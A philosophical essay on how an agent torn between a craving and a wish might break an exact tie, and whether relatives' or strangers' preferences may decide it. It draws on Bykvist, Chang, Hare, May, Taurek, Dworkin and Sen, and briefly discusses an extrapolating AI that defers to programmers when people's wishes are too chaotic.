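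Most attempts to break a tie with something else the agent wants face the same dilemma. Nora can avoid it if her third-order preference is conditional, so that she wants her wish to win only if the two levels are equal. Such a preference adds nothing to either side and has no effect if her desire is stronger by even 0.05. It works as a *lexical rule*, under which a second consideration counts only when the first leaves the options exactly equal.

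### Doing what she feels like

People often settle small ties by doing what they feel like. Tanyi (2009), in *Desires as additional reasons*, asks whether a desire can give someone an extra reason in such cases. Many philosophers think it can't. On their view, a man who wants a pear wants it for reasons, such as its taste, and his desire adds no further reason to eat it. Ties look like a counterexample. If the man has equally good reasons to eat a pear and a banana, but feels more like a pear, it seems he should have the pear.

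Tanyi first sets aside cases in which someone wants only one of the options. For example, a gifted young pianist finds the piano boring and wants to do philosophy instead. Even if the two careers are equally worthwhile, we could say that a career's merits give him reasons only if he wants that career. He then has reasons only for philosophy, so there was never a tie, and we needn't say that his desire adds a reason. Nora can't use this solution because she has an attitude in favour of each option.

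The man with the fruit wants both, so we need to explain how he can want the pear more without thinking it better. Chang's explanation is that he has a second desire, a simple attraction to the pear that isn't based on any of its features. Tanyi suggests that his ordinary desire for the pear may just be stronger than his reasons warrant.

Tanyi thinks it is best to treat "do what you feel like" as a procedure that people have further reasons to adopt. Following it makes life more spontaneous when the choice is trivial, can be a form of self-realisation when someone is choosing a career, and nearly always saves effort. This would explain why the procedure seems suitable for choosing fruit but not for deciding which drowning strangers to save. Chang replies that someone choosing between two equally delicious dinners can have the one she feels like without relying on any such procedure. But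 Tanyi points out that Chang also thinks inclinations are irrelevant to the drowning strangers, so she needs some standard to distinguish the cases. Tanyi admits that the reasons for using the procedure could also be tied, though nothing requires a tie at every level.

This analysis assumes that reasons are independent of desires. If what is good for Nora depends on what she would want, then how much she feels like smoking has already been counted. The analysis is more useful on Watson's view, where the tie is between two things she values and her desires haven't been counted yet. She could then break the tie by following her craving. But Nora minds being moved by her craving, unlike the man with the fruit, who doesn't mind being moved by his desire for a pear. Tanyi notes that the higher-order reasons may sometimes favour the option the agent wants less. They probably do in Nora's case if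 her idea of self-realisation includes not being governed by cravings.

### When the choice changes the preference

Nora could also ask which outcome she would be glad of afterwards, but she might be glad of either. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever life he leads, he will prefer it to the other. If the two lives are equally worthwhile and his preference is supposed to break the tie, we need to know which of his possible preferences to use.

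Suppose a drug would permanently end Nora's cravings. If she takes it, she will be pleased to be rid of them. If she doesn't, she will gradually stop minding them and become a contented smoker. The invented figures below measure how strongly she would favour each life as a whole in each case.

| | Her attitude to life with the craving | Her attitude to life without it |
|---|---|---|
| If she keeps the craving | 6 | 2 |
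| If she takes the drug | 1 | 8 |

If we judge her options by the preference she actually ends up with, whatever she does will turn out to have been best. This can't help her decide, because she would have to know what she was going to do before she could work out what she should do.

More information needn't make the two possible Noras agree either, because what a fully informed person wants still depends on her character, and the drug might change Nora's. Bykvist considers defining her ideal preferences as those that match what is objectively worth wanting. The two Noras would then agree, but they would also be indifferent between equally worthwhile lives, so Nora's preferences could no longer break the tie.

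Bykvist proposes that each possible self judge only the life she would lead. In the table, this means comparing the 6 with the 8 and ignoring the other two numbers, so Nora should take the drug. This proposal requires comparing the strength of attitudes between two versions of one person. Bykvist thinks we can do this, since we already make sense of claims such as "Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath". The two numbers could still be equal.

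Bykvist's rule can, oddly, recommend the drug even when Nora would prefer life with the craving whether or not she took it. Suppose that if she kept the craving, she would feel neutral about her life (0) and slightly dislike the thought of life without the craving (−2). If she took the drug, she would favour her life at 6, but would favour life with the craving at 8. The rule still recommends the drug because 6 is more than 0. Bykvist accepts such results because he thinks it is better to lead a life one favours than a life one is indifferent to. But a drug that made Nora more enthusiastic about everything could produce the same numbers. Her added enthusiasm might be a good reason to take it, but would have little to do with whether she should be free of her craving.

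The rule also gives no weight to what Nora thinks now. Some people want to get married only if they will still want to be married afterwards, but Bykvist observes that ideals are not usually conditional in this way. He wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even in a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy. Nora might similarly want to be free of her craving even if she would otherwise stop minding it, in which case the prospect of becoming a contented smoker wouldn't reassure her. Bykvist sets aside conflicts between a person's preferences at different times. His rule is also of little use in deciding whether to smoke a single cigarette, because one cigarette will hardly change her.

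### Picking one

Nora could smoke or not smoke, without a reason for doing one rather than the other. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this *picking* in 1977, and distinguished it from choosing, which is based on a preference. In a later example, Ullmann-Margalit describes someone who wants a sweet and may take one from a bowl of apparently identical ones. She has a reason to take a sweet, but no reason to take any particular one. A sensible person would still take one, although Leibniz had claimed that there can be no choice between things that are absolutely indifferent.

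Nora has a similar reason to pick, because she doesn't want to spend her whole break standing at the drawer. If the options are exactly tied, neither pick is a mistake. Her situation differs from the sweets in that she will have something to regret whichever she picks. A person who takes the left-hand sweet loses nothing by leaving the right-hand one. If Nora smokes, she frustrates a wish of strength 6, and if she refrains, she misses a cigarette she wanted just as much.

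She could also toss a coin, which Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes from picking. If Nora tries to pick without a reason, she may pick the cigarette nine times out of ten, which suggests that her craving is determining the choice. The craving can't influence a fair coin, provided she doesn't toss it again when she dislikes the result. Some people toss a coin to find out which result they were hoping for. If Nora is disappointed by "refrain", perhaps the options weren't tied. But she might have been equally disappointed by "smoke", like the person in Yudkowsky's example who complains about the banana whether or not he gets it.

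Picking works less well when the choices add up. Suppose her craving would fade after fourteen days without a cigarette, and she tosses a coin each day to decide whether to smoke. She would smoke on about half of all days and almost certainly keep her craving, because the probability of getting through a given fortnight without smoking is 1 in 16,384. Even if each day's options are tied when taken separately, she may have a clear preference between giving up for good and smoking every other day, so she should compare those plans before tossing a coin.

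### Making a commitment

Picking can also seem too casual for an important decision. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang imagines a woman choosing between careers as a philosopher and a trapeze artist. She has looked into both thoroughly and is practically certain that her reasons don't favour either. It would be odd for her to pick a career the way she might pick a can of soup. It seems more appropriate to go on thinking, even though she has nothing left to find out.

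On Chang's explanation, the agent can still create a reason. Someone who takes the sweet sound of the harp as a reason to play can, in the right conditions, make it one by an act of will. According to Chang, people have this power only when their other reasons don't settle what to do, so a mafioso can't make it right to kill his enemies just by deciding to treat their deaths as worth bringing about.

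Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, applies the idea to personal relationships. Harry is $50 short of the price of a theatre ticket. You probably have no special reason to give him the money if he is your barista, but you may have one if he is your partner. Chang thinks that committing yourself to Harry involves willing his interests to be reasons for you. You may have been free to commit yourself or not, without being irrational either way.

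Nora could make such a commitment by deciding that being in charge of her mornings is what matters to her. This would differ from promising herself to quit. Chang mentions Connie Rosati's observation that breaking a promise to oneself to stop smoking is different from changing one's mind about whether to hold oneself to it. Breaking the promise is bad because one lets oneself down, whereas Chang's commitment is supposed to change which reasons Nora has.

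The obvious objection is that the agent's commitment creates the reason she claims to follow. If Nora says she is refraining because her mornings matter to her, but they are decisive only because she decided they would be, then that reason can't have guided her decision. She would have been equally justified in making the taste decisive instead. Tanyi notes that Broome and others deny that an intention gives someone a reason, even in a tie.

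Chang's theory is that the agent creates the reason, and she grants in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that such powers seem mysterious. Her theory is more convincing about what happens after the commitment. A commitment Nora makes on Monday could explain why she should turn down a cigarette on Thursday, and it would spare her from tossing a coin every day. But it doesn't explain why she should have committed herself to refraining rather than smoking, since her earlier reasons left that choice arbitrary.

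Chang's theory also doesn't apply to exact ties. Chang says in a footnote that a person's other reasons must be on a par, which on her view is different from being equal, before the person's will can add to them. If Nora's options are exactly equal, a commitment can't give her a reason to prefer one, and she can only pick.

Commitments and picks are also hard to use in an extrapolation. If the extrapolated Nora could equally well go either way, asking what she would do produces spread instead of an answer. If she would commit herself to refraining, the ordinary Nora still hasn't, and it is hard to see why a commitment should bind someone who never made it. Nora isn't engaged to a man just because a better-informed version of her would have accepted his proposal.

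### Waiting, or choosing what she can undo

When people can't decide, they often put the decision off or take the option they can reverse. This can be sensible for Nora, who could take a drug that permanently ends her craving. Suppose keeping the craving and losing it seem equally good now, but in a year she will discover that one is better for her by 4, with each equally likely to be the better one. If she takes the drug today, she is equally likely to gain or lose 4 compared with keeping the craving, so on average she gains nothing. If she waits, she can take the drug if losing the craving turns out to be better, and otherwise keep the craving. She is then equally likely to gain 4 or nothing, so on average she gains 2. She should wait unless waiting itself makes her worse off by more than 2.

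In this example, however, waiting is better by Nora's own standards because it gives her a chance to learn something. Once she includes that benefit, waiting and taking the drug today were never equal, so she isn't using a neutral rule to break a tie. The extrapolated Nora already knows what there is to know, so she can't gain from waiting in this way. She might have other reasons to wait, such as expecting her attitudes to change or liking to have the choice open, but she might not. Some people would rather be rid of an option that keeps tempting them.

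Postponing a decision also has effects. If Nora puts off deciding about today's cigarette until her break is over, she goes without it, which favours her wish over her desire for today, just as deciding not to smoke would. Putting off the drug favours her desire, because she keeps her craving in the meantime. Which option is easiest to undo can also depend on how far ahead she looks. If she smokes a cigarette today, she can still refuse one tomorrow, but if each cigarette slightly strengthens her craving, the combined effect of many such choices may be hard to reverse.

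### Helping someone whose preferences don't fit together

A friend or an AI that wants to help Nora still has to do something, even if neither option is better for her. Arbital discusses a related case, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experimenters can produce circular preferences like these by making each pair of options draw attention to a different quality. His preferences are not tied, but they leave a helper in a similar position, because whichever topping the helper picks, he prefers another.

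Arbital suggests four ways to help him:

- Give him the topping he would pick if he had to choose from all three at once.
- Work out which he would enjoy most, judging by the activity in his brain, and offer him that.
- Let him choose his own toppings, and concentrate on making sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.
- Work out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences are circular. If this depends heavily on how someone explains it to him, go back to one of the other three.

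It also lists some responses that don't help. The helper could refuse to deal with him because his preferences are incoherent, or give him green peppers, which are the helper's favourite topping but which he likes less than any of the three. The helper could also give him pepperoni because it would taste best, even though he is a vegetarian.

Most of these suggestions offer little help in Nora's case. She has only two options, so asking her to consider them all at once changes nothing, and she already understands her conflict. Going by enjoyment would probably mean giving her the cigarette, but this is uncomfortably close to giving the vegetarian pepperoni, since each has a standing objection to something they would enjoy. Enjoyment seems a fair guide among the pizza toppings because he doesn't object to any of them. That leaves the third suggestion, letting her decide for herself and protecting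 her from things that neither side of her wants, such as a contaminated cigarette.

Arbital's advice about the two people who want different juice is more definite. The helper should look for a juice that suits both, and toss a coin only if there isn't one. A friend could likewise suggest spending Nora's break outside together without cigarettes. If Nora still wants to smoke, the case for tossing a coin is weaker than it was with the juice, because an equal chance of winning is fair to two people, but a desire and a wish can't be treated unfairly. The coin would only save her friend from having to pick, and Nora could toss it herself.

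Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal is stricter about what a newly built AI should do when working from humanity's extrapolated wishes. Muddle and spread both add to what he calls chaos in the system. When there is too much chaos, he says the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, he wants the attempt to "fail visibly and safely".

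This rule suits a different situation from the coin flip over juice, so the two need not conflict. The person who brings the juice knows what both people want and can't satisfy both, and the loser gets a drink he doesn't much like. An AI that finds chaos in its results may have misunderstood what people want, and a guess would hide the mistake from the only people able to correct it. Yudkowsky's rule therefore makes most sense when nobody is sure that the tie is real. If the programmer checks and finds that Nora's two attitudes are equal, the AI will have avoided an error, but the programmer will know no more than Nora does about whether she should smoke.

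## Whether other people's preferences may break the tie

Suppose Nora can either take the drug that permanently ends her craving or keep the craving and go on smoking, and the two options are exactly tied by her own standards. Keeping the craving and never giving in to it would be worse than either. She has no further preference to break the tie. She could toss a coin, but other people also have preferences about what she does. Her sister, her flatmate and an aunt who lives abroad would like her to lose the craving, while a friend she smokes with would miss the company. On balance, these people would rather she took the drug.

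### Four ways their preferences could count

Nora loves her sister and wants to spare her the worry. That preference is Nora's own, so it belonged in her total from the start, and using her sister's preferences to break the tie would count it twice.

Other people's preferences can also be evidence. A friend of twenty years may want Nora to give up because she remembers how cheerful Nora was the last time she gave up. Hearing this could correct a mistake by Nora, or by someone trying to work out what she would want. But the extrapolated Nora already knows this, so the friend's preference can't change a balance that takes all the facts into account.

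The flatmate has asthma, so he can reasonably ask Nora to keep smoke out of the kitchen. That gives him a claim on whoever is about to act, whether Nora or a visitor bringing her cigarettes. His claim doesn't depend on a tie, because it could be a good reason not to smoke indoors even if, by Nora's own standards, smoking there were better by 2. It bears on what someone ought to do rather than on what Nora wants.

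Nora hardly ever thinks about her aunt. The aunt knows nothing about the matter that Nora doesn't, and she will never breathe any of the smoke. She just likes the idea of a niece without cravings. If her preference matters at all, it matters as a pure tie-breaker, settling the choice only because nothing else has.

Once we know that Nora's options are exactly tied, we have already counted her concern for her sister and anything her old friend could tell her. We have not yet counted the flatmate's claim or the aunt's preference. The flatmate's claim would matter even without a tie, so it needs no special rule, but the aunt's preference does need one.

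### Hare's argument that understanding a preference means sharing it

We wouldn't need a rule for the aunt either if a fully informed Nora would come to share the aunt's preference. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare argued that anyone who fully grasps what another person wants acquires a matching preference. In *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (2009), Rabinowicz illustrates the argument with a professor who has to meet two students, John and Mary.

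A professor wants to cycle to the office, but John and Mary, two students who are waiting for him, want him to drive. His preference has a strength of 4, and theirs have strengths of 3 and 2. Hare holds that a moral judgement must apply equally to every version of a situation, whoever occupies each role. So the professor imagines being John, with John's body, beliefs and desires, and then being Mary. According to Hare, he can't fully know what John wants without wanting the same thing, just as strongly, for the case in which he is in John's position. The conflict between three people is now a conflict among the professor's own preferences about cycling, which have strengths of 4, −3 and −2. They add up to −1, so he should drive.

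Rabinowicz doubts that understanding a preference always means sharing it. A kind man who imagines being a sadist knows that he would then want to cause pain, but he still doesn't want his imagined self to cause it. So the principle needs an exception for preferences that someone regards as corrupt or irrational.

The argument also has a gap, which G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson pointed out in the 1980s. The professor wants to cycle in the actual situation. His new preferences are about imaginary situations in which he is John or Mary, and cycling to work today wouldn't frustrate them, so he has no conflict to settle. Hare's answer was to take one preference, apply it to every version of the situation, and check whether it is outweighed in any of them. This works with one student, but with two, the professor's 4 outweighs John's 3 in one imaginary situation and Mary's 2 in the other. He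 would cycle, although the students' preferences together outweigh his.

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to fill the gap in 1996. They asked the professor to adopt one preference for all three situations, as close as possible to the three he already has. If he measures closeness by adding up the squares of the differences, as in ordinary geometry, the answer is the average, −1/3, and he should drive. If he adds up the sizes of the differences without squaring them, the answer needn't be the average. For preferences of 6, 0 and −3, it is 0, whereas the average is 1. For two preferences of 3 and −2, every number from −2 to 3 is equally close, so the method doesn't select one. Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain why the utilitarian answer should require squaring the differences.

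Rabinowicz also considers Daniel Elstein's suggestion that the professor first treat each preference as a reason that applies in all three situations, and then add up the reasons. This gives −1, as Hare wanted, but Rabinowicz doesn't know what would justify the first step. Zeno Vendler had denied that there was a gap, arguing that imagining being John is only viewing the actual situation from John's perspective. Rabinowicz replies that the professor would then no longer be imagining himself. Since the professor endorses his imagined preferences out of concern for himself, he would have no reason to endorse John's.

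So Nora can understand exactly why her aunt wants the craving gone without wanting it gone any more than she did before. At most, she acquires a preference about a case in which she is her aunt. If Hare's argument did succeed, outsiders' preferences would count in full, not just as tie-breakers. An outside preference of 1 would then outweigh a lead of 0.9 that one option has by Nora's own standards.

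### A rule for exact ties only

A lexical rule would limit outsiders to breaking ties. We first find the options that are best by Nora's own standards. If only one is best, she should have it. If two or more tie exactly, we choose the one outsiders prefer on balance.

The main alternative is a weighted sum, in which we multiply the outsiders' preference by a fixed weight and add it to Nora's total. Suppose outsiders have a net preference of 1 for her losing the craving, on the same scale as Nora's figures.

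| Situation | Lexical rule | Sum with outside weight 0.05 | Sum with outside weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's options are exactly tied | lose the craving | lose the craving | lose the craving |
| Keeping it is better by 0.1 | keep it | keep it (0.1 against 0.05) | lose it (0.1 against 0.2) |
| Keeping it is better by 0.1, and outsiders prefer losing it by 1,000 | keep it | lose it (0.1 against 50) | lose it (0.1 against 200) |

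Under the lexical rule, outsiders can't override Nora, however many there are or however strongly they feel. With a weighted sum, giving their preferences any positive weight would let enough of them override her. The lexical rule also means we don't have to decide how much an outsider's preference should count compared with hers.

But under the lexical rule, a great deal depends on whether the tie is exact. If Nora's own standards favour keeping the craving by 0.001, the outsiders have no influence, and they miss out on something worth 1 so that she can gain 0.001. If that difference disappears, their preferences decide the outcome. A weighted sum also switches from one option to the other at some point, but the combined values are equal there, so a small error near that point loses little value.

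The jump violates the last of the four conditions behind Harsanyi's theorem. Under the lexical rule, a one-in-a-million chance of a slight improvement for Nora outranks the certainty of pleasing everyone else, if the two prospects are otherwise the same. A defender could say this is what it means for a decision to be hers. People don't usually think they should give up a small part of their say over their own desires because enough relatives would enjoy it, but at an exact tie Nora gives up nothing by letting their preferences decide.

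Anyone using the rule would have to allow for measurement error, perhaps by treating differences of less than 0.1 as ties. Outsiders could then move Nora to a much worse option through a series of small losses, each counted as a tie. To prevent this, we should always compare an option with the best one available to her, not with the last one chosen.

If Nora's options are on a par rather than equal, the rule doesn't apply, and an outsider's slight preference need not make either option better. We could extend the rule so that outsiders decide whenever neither option is better by her own standards. But parity is supposed to be common in important decisions, such as choosing a career, so the extension would give outsiders far more power. It could also make Nora worse off, since a series of choices between options on a par can take her from a free cigarette to one she pays for.

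### What speaks for letting outsiders decide

The best argument for the lexical rule is that it gives outsiders what they want without leaving Nora worse off by her own standards. If she tosses a coin instead, they have an even chance of getting an outcome they prefer by 1, which is worth 0.5 to them on average, whereas the rule gives them the full 1.

Another argument comes from voting theory. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, identified a set of conditions that only majority rule satisfies when there are two options. One of them, *positive responsiveness*, requires that if the options are tied and a single voter changes her mind in favour of one, that option wins. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, describe the other two main conditions, which are that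 the result must not depend on the names of the voters or of the options.

We could think of Nora's desire and her wish as two opposing votes. If the aunt had no opinion and then came to favour losing the craving, a responsive rule would let the aunt's preference break the tie. But full majority rule would go too far, because three relatives could outvote Nora even if her desire and her wish agreed. The lexical rule keeps responsiveness but drops the condition that votes count equally whoever casts them, because it puts Nora's preferences first on the grounds that they are hers.

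May's condition also applies only to people who already have a vote, so it doesn't show that the aunt has one. And letting a tie stand doesn't always mean treating people unequally. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, points out that a unanimity rule gives everyone the same veto, even though changing one vote often doesn't change the outcome. A two-thirds majority rule also treats voters equally, even though one changed vote often makes no difference. So Nora could toss her coin without treating her aunt as less important than anyone else.

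How we consult the outsiders also matters, because Nora has three options. Imagine that seven outsiders rank all of them:

| Number of outsiders | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | keep and smoke | lose the craving | keep and abstain |
| 2 | lose the craving | keep and abstain | keep and smoke |
| 1 | lose the craving | keep and smoke | keep and abstain |
| 1 | keep and abstain | keep and smoke | lose the craving |

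If each first choice scores 2 points and each second choice scores 1, losing the craving wins with 9 points, against 8 for smoking and 4 for abstaining. But four of the seven prefer smoking to losing the craving. The scoring method gives a different answer only because the outsiders also ranked abstaining, which nobody was going to choose. Horan and colleagues cite this pattern as a known fault of scoring methods. They show that where one option beats every other in pairwise votes, choosing it is the only method that satisfies versions of May's conditions and gives the same result when we remove losing options. In Nora's case, the simplest approach would be to ask the outsiders only about the two tied options.

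### Ties between lives

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar question in the ethics of rescue. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett 2009) describes a case where you have enough medicine to save either Alan, who needs all of it, or both Bob and Christine, who need half each. John Taurek argued in 1977 that you may choose either option, and said he would toss a coin.

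Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon reply with an argument about ties, meant to show that you should save the larger number without adding up different people's claims. If only Alan and Bob needed the medicine, their claims would balance. When Christine joins Bob, her life must make some difference, or you would be deciding as though she weren't there, so her claim should break the tie.

*Saving the Greatest Number* (Brooks 2002) describes an objection from Michael Otsuka's *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (2000). The objection is that Christine's claim alone only equals Alan's and outweighs it only when combined with Bob's, so the argument does rely on the claims of a group. Doggett objects on different grounds, arguing that Christine makes a difference even if you may save either group, because if you save Bob you have to save her too.

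The aunt's position is weaker than Christine's in this respect. On its own, her preference of 1 is far too weak to match Nora's desire to smoke, which has a strength of 6. It prevails only because Nora's wish has already balanced that desire. Someone who shares Otsuka's worry might say that the aunt's preference is being combined with Nora's wish to outweigh the desire.

Iwao Hirose's defence of saving the larger group, which Brooks also discusses, suggests a reply. Saving Alan alone and saving Bob alone would be equally good. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Bob alone, because it is better for Christine and worse for nobody. So it is also better than saving Alan alone. Brooks objects that you can't save Bob alone, since Christine is with him, but we can compare outcomes that aren't available. Similarly, if the aunt didn't care, losing the craving and keeping it would be equally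 good. Losing it when she does care is better for her and no worse for Nora, so it is better than keeping it. This argument doesn't add the aunt's preference to Nora's wish. But it requires exact equality, and "better" here means better when we consider both women, not by Nora's own standards.

The outsiders' overall preference of 1 also combines different people's preferences, since the sister, flatmate, aunt and friend disagree. But refusing to combine them would cause trouble too. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka imagines four people with paralysed limbs and three pills. A single pill would restore both arms to any of the first three. The fourth would recover one arm with the first pill, the other arm with the second and a leg with the third. Someone who compares people only one against one will always prefer to move a pill from the fourth person to one of the others,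 because it would restore two limbs instead of one. But her preferences are circular, because she will also prefer giving the fourth person all three pills to giving the first three one each. The fourth would then recover three limbs, while no one else could recover more than two.

Christine also has much more at stake than the aunt. Kamm discusses a case closer to the aunt's in *Aggregation and Two Moral Methods* (2005). You can save one person's life, or save a different person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Many people think you should still toss a coin, because a sore throat is too trivial to decide who lives. If they are right, an extra benefit doesn't always break a tie, even when nothing on the other side offsets it.

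In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé (2025) explain this judgement by appealing to fairness. When two people have equal claims to rescue, each is entitled to a 50 per cent chance. If you break the tie by choosing to cure a sore throat as well, one of them loses that chance. No number of sore throats could justify that loss, but a weightier benefit might. Kamm thinks that no number of cases of paralysis in one leg could outweigh a single death, but that preventing one such case could break a tie between saving one person's life and saving another's. On Bourguignon and Mossé's account, this is because paralysis in one leg is serious enough to weigh against a 50 per cent chance of life, though not against life itself.

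This explanation doesn't apply to Nora, because her desire and her wish, unlike two people, have no claim to a fair chance. The sore-throat case is therefore a weaker objection to the lexical rule than it first seems. It can still seem wrong for an aunt's passing fancy to determine which desires Nora will have, probably because the desires are Nora's.

### Whether the result is still Nora's

Nora's preferences would be evenly balanced after extrapolation, and her aunt's opinion doesn't change this. A defender of the lexical rule should accept this and say that the rule, like a coin toss, is only a way to decide what to do.

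Nora might still prefer the coin, because if outsiders decide whenever her own preferences are exactly balanced, her life follows their wishes in those cases, even if they are kind and never make her worse off. Many people would mind this. If Nora does, losing the craving because her family wants her to is worse for her than losing it because a coin came up tails, and we should have included this in the comparison. So the rule can't be harmless by her standards if she objects to how it works.

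The outsiders' motives also matter. Suppose the sister wants only what is best for Nora. Once she learns that both options are equally good for Nora, she has no reason to prefer either. A fully informed, purely benevolent outsider would therefore have no preference between exactly tied options. If an informed outsider still has a preference, it must come from their own interests, their ideals about how people should live, or some less admirable source.

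This makes it harder to set aside an objection by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In the 1970s he distinguished *personal preferences*, about what someone has or does herself, from *external preferences*, about what others have or do. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a swimming pool, and counts the votes of people who never swim but admire those who do. The swimmers then benefit from other people's approval of their way of life as well as from their own wish to swim. Dworkin thought that counting external preferences this way failed to treat people as equals.

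The aunt's preference is a clear example of an external one. If we exclude such preferences, we are left with those of people like the flatmate, whose own breathing is at stake, and they already have claims. The pure tie-breaker would then have almost no preferences to count. A defender can reply that Dworkin was concerned with external preferences that outweigh someone's personal ones, and under the lexical rule they never do. This is a good reply to the worry about how much Nora loses, but a weaker one to the worry about respect, because the outcome would still depend on what other people thought of smokers.

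In 1977 Harsanyi argued that utilitarians should ignore antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Suppose a former boyfriend wants Nora to keep her craving because he enjoys the thought of her struggling with it. Under the lexical rule, his preference can't make her worse off by her own standards, because it can only decide between options that are equally good by those standards. But there is no reason to satisfy it, and ignoring it doesn't make her worse off either. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi also distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones. If we idealise Nora's preferences because people make mistakes, we should idealise the outsiders' preferences too. Otherwise a mistaken belief held by the aunt could break the tie.

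### Sen's paradox

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even a very modest respect for other people's preferences can conflict with letting people decide personal matters for themselves. His example involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, one prudish and one not. The prude most wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man most wants the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread.

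If each man decides what he reads, then nobody reading the book is better than the prude reading it, and the other man reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the other man reading it, so each outcome is worse than one of the others. To avoid the circle, we have to give up either someone's right to decide what he reads or the principle that what everybody prefers is better.

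Sen's condition protects a person's choice only where she strictly prefers one option. If Nora is exactly balanced, deciding in line with other people's preferences doesn't overrule any preference of hers, so the lexical rule respects the condition.

The paradox does show a drawback of the lexical rule when someone's own preferences are nearly tied. Suppose Nora's colleague Omar also smokes. Each prefers to keep their own craving by a margin of 0.1 but wants the other to lose theirs by a margin of 1, and neither has yet counted the other's preference in deciding about their own craving. The lexical rule lets both keep their cravings, though both would prefer that they both take the drug, since each would lose 0.1 and gain 1. A weighted sum that gives outside preferences a weight of 0.2 would have them both take it. They could also agree to give up together, without anyone else deciding for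 them. If each were exactly balanced about their own craving, the lexical rule would have both take the drug, and neither would have to give anything up.

### When outsiders helped to cause the tie

Larry learned from the people around him to be ashamed of wanting other men. His case is harder if some of his disgust survives extrapolation. Suppose his attraction and his remaining wish to be rid of it each have a strength of 6, and 2 of the wish's 6 came from his neighbours' disapproval. Without them, he would have favoured keeping his attraction by 2. If we use the neighbours' preferences to break the tie, their disapproval counts twice, once through Larry's wish and again as their own preference.

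We can't solve this by subtracting every attitude that came from other people, because those attitudes still belong to the person who has them. Nora may have learned to like cigarettes from friends who smoked, and a child may love music because her parents did. If a music teacher votes for a new concert hall alongside pupils who love music because of her, she isn't voting twice.

Unlike the music teacher, Larry's neighbours taught him something false about himself and made him suffer for his desires. If the neighbours were informed, they might no longer disapprove, and the problem would disappear. If they still disapproved, we would have good reason to exclude them, since people shouldn't gain a say over someone's desires by shaming him. If nearly everyone in his society had taken part in the shaming, there might be hardly anyone left to ask. Larry could then toss a coin or make his own choice,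 and either would be better than consulting the people who shamed him.

The rule seems to give people little extra reason to pressure others into exact ties. If the neighbours can shame Larry into an exact tie, they can usually shame him a little further and win without the rule. They have more reason to try if we treat near-ties as ties, because they can then stop sooner.

### When the rule is defensible

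The rule is defensible only if the tie is real. The tie shouldn't come from a method that makes every conflict balance, such as stretching both of Nora's scales to the same length, and a small improvement by her own standards should be enough to break it. She should also have had the chance to say whether she minds other people deciding. If they can ask her, nobody should give her a permanent drug just because her own desires were balanced and her relatives' preferences weren't.

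The outsiders should know the relevant facts, and their preferences shouldn't come from ill will or continue the pressure that helped create the conflict. They should choose only between the options tied for best. Whoever acts on their answer should be honest that it settles what to do, not what Nora wants.

If all this holds, letting the aunt decide is much like letting a friend choose the film when one doesn't mind which to see. Nora may do it as a kindness, but tossing a coin instead wouldn't be a mistake. The flatmate is different, because his asthma gives her a reason to consider him whether or not her own preferences are tied.

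## Tied individuals inside a group extrapolation

Under the lexical rule, other people's preferences mattered only if Nora's own were exactly tied. An AI that acted on everyone's combined extrapolated wishes might not need such a rule. Suppose it added them up. Nora's desire would count 6 towards keeping her craving and her wish would count 6 towards losing it, so her net contribution would be zero and other people's wishes would decide the outcome. Her aunt would no longer be an outsider, because the aunt's wishes would be included in the sum.

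But a plain sum needs no special rule for ties because it never protects Nora's choice. Like the weighted sum of outsiders' preferences, it would let enough people override her even when she wasn't tied. If eight billion people each preferred, by a millionth of a unit, that she lose the craving, their preferences would add up to 8,000 units.

The sum harms her least when her own desires are exactly tied, unless she minds strangers deciding. If she does mind, her objection counts as one more number in the sum, and an objection of strength 3 makes no difference against 8,000. Someone who thinks all preferences matter equally may accept this, since the strangers do each care a little. Anyone who shares Dworkin's worry about external preferences will want to leave out most of the 8,000.

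### Number, strength and muddle

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes *cohere*, rather than on a plain sum of them. Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them. Coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition reduces it less. He added that countering coherence should be easier than creating it.

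The result can therefore differ from a majority vote. In his example, 10 per cent of humanity with a strong, unmuddled preference might counter 60 per cent with a minor, muddled one. He gives no formula for weighing the two. Suppose each person in the majority has a muddled wish of strength 1, which counts for a fifth of its strength, and each person in the minority has a clear wish of strength 3. For every hundred people, the totals are 12 and 30, so the minority prevails. If muddled wishes counted for half instead, both totals would be 30. Whether a population is tied could depend on the size of this discount, which nobody has specified.

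Nora's conflict is muddle in Yudkowsky's sense. Discounting her contribution for muddle makes no difference at an exact tie, because her contribution is already zero. But suppose her desire has a strength of 6 and her wish only 5, so that she favours keeping the craving by 1. Her aunt, who has no conflict about it, favours losing it by 1. In a plain sum they cancel out, but if muddle halves Nora's contribution, the aunt wins by 0.5. People who are torn about their own desires would then have less say over them than relatives who find the question easy. The discount makes sense when muddle is a sign that the AI has misunderstood someone, but Nora's two attitudes are both clear, even though they conflict.

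### Preventing things and bringing them about

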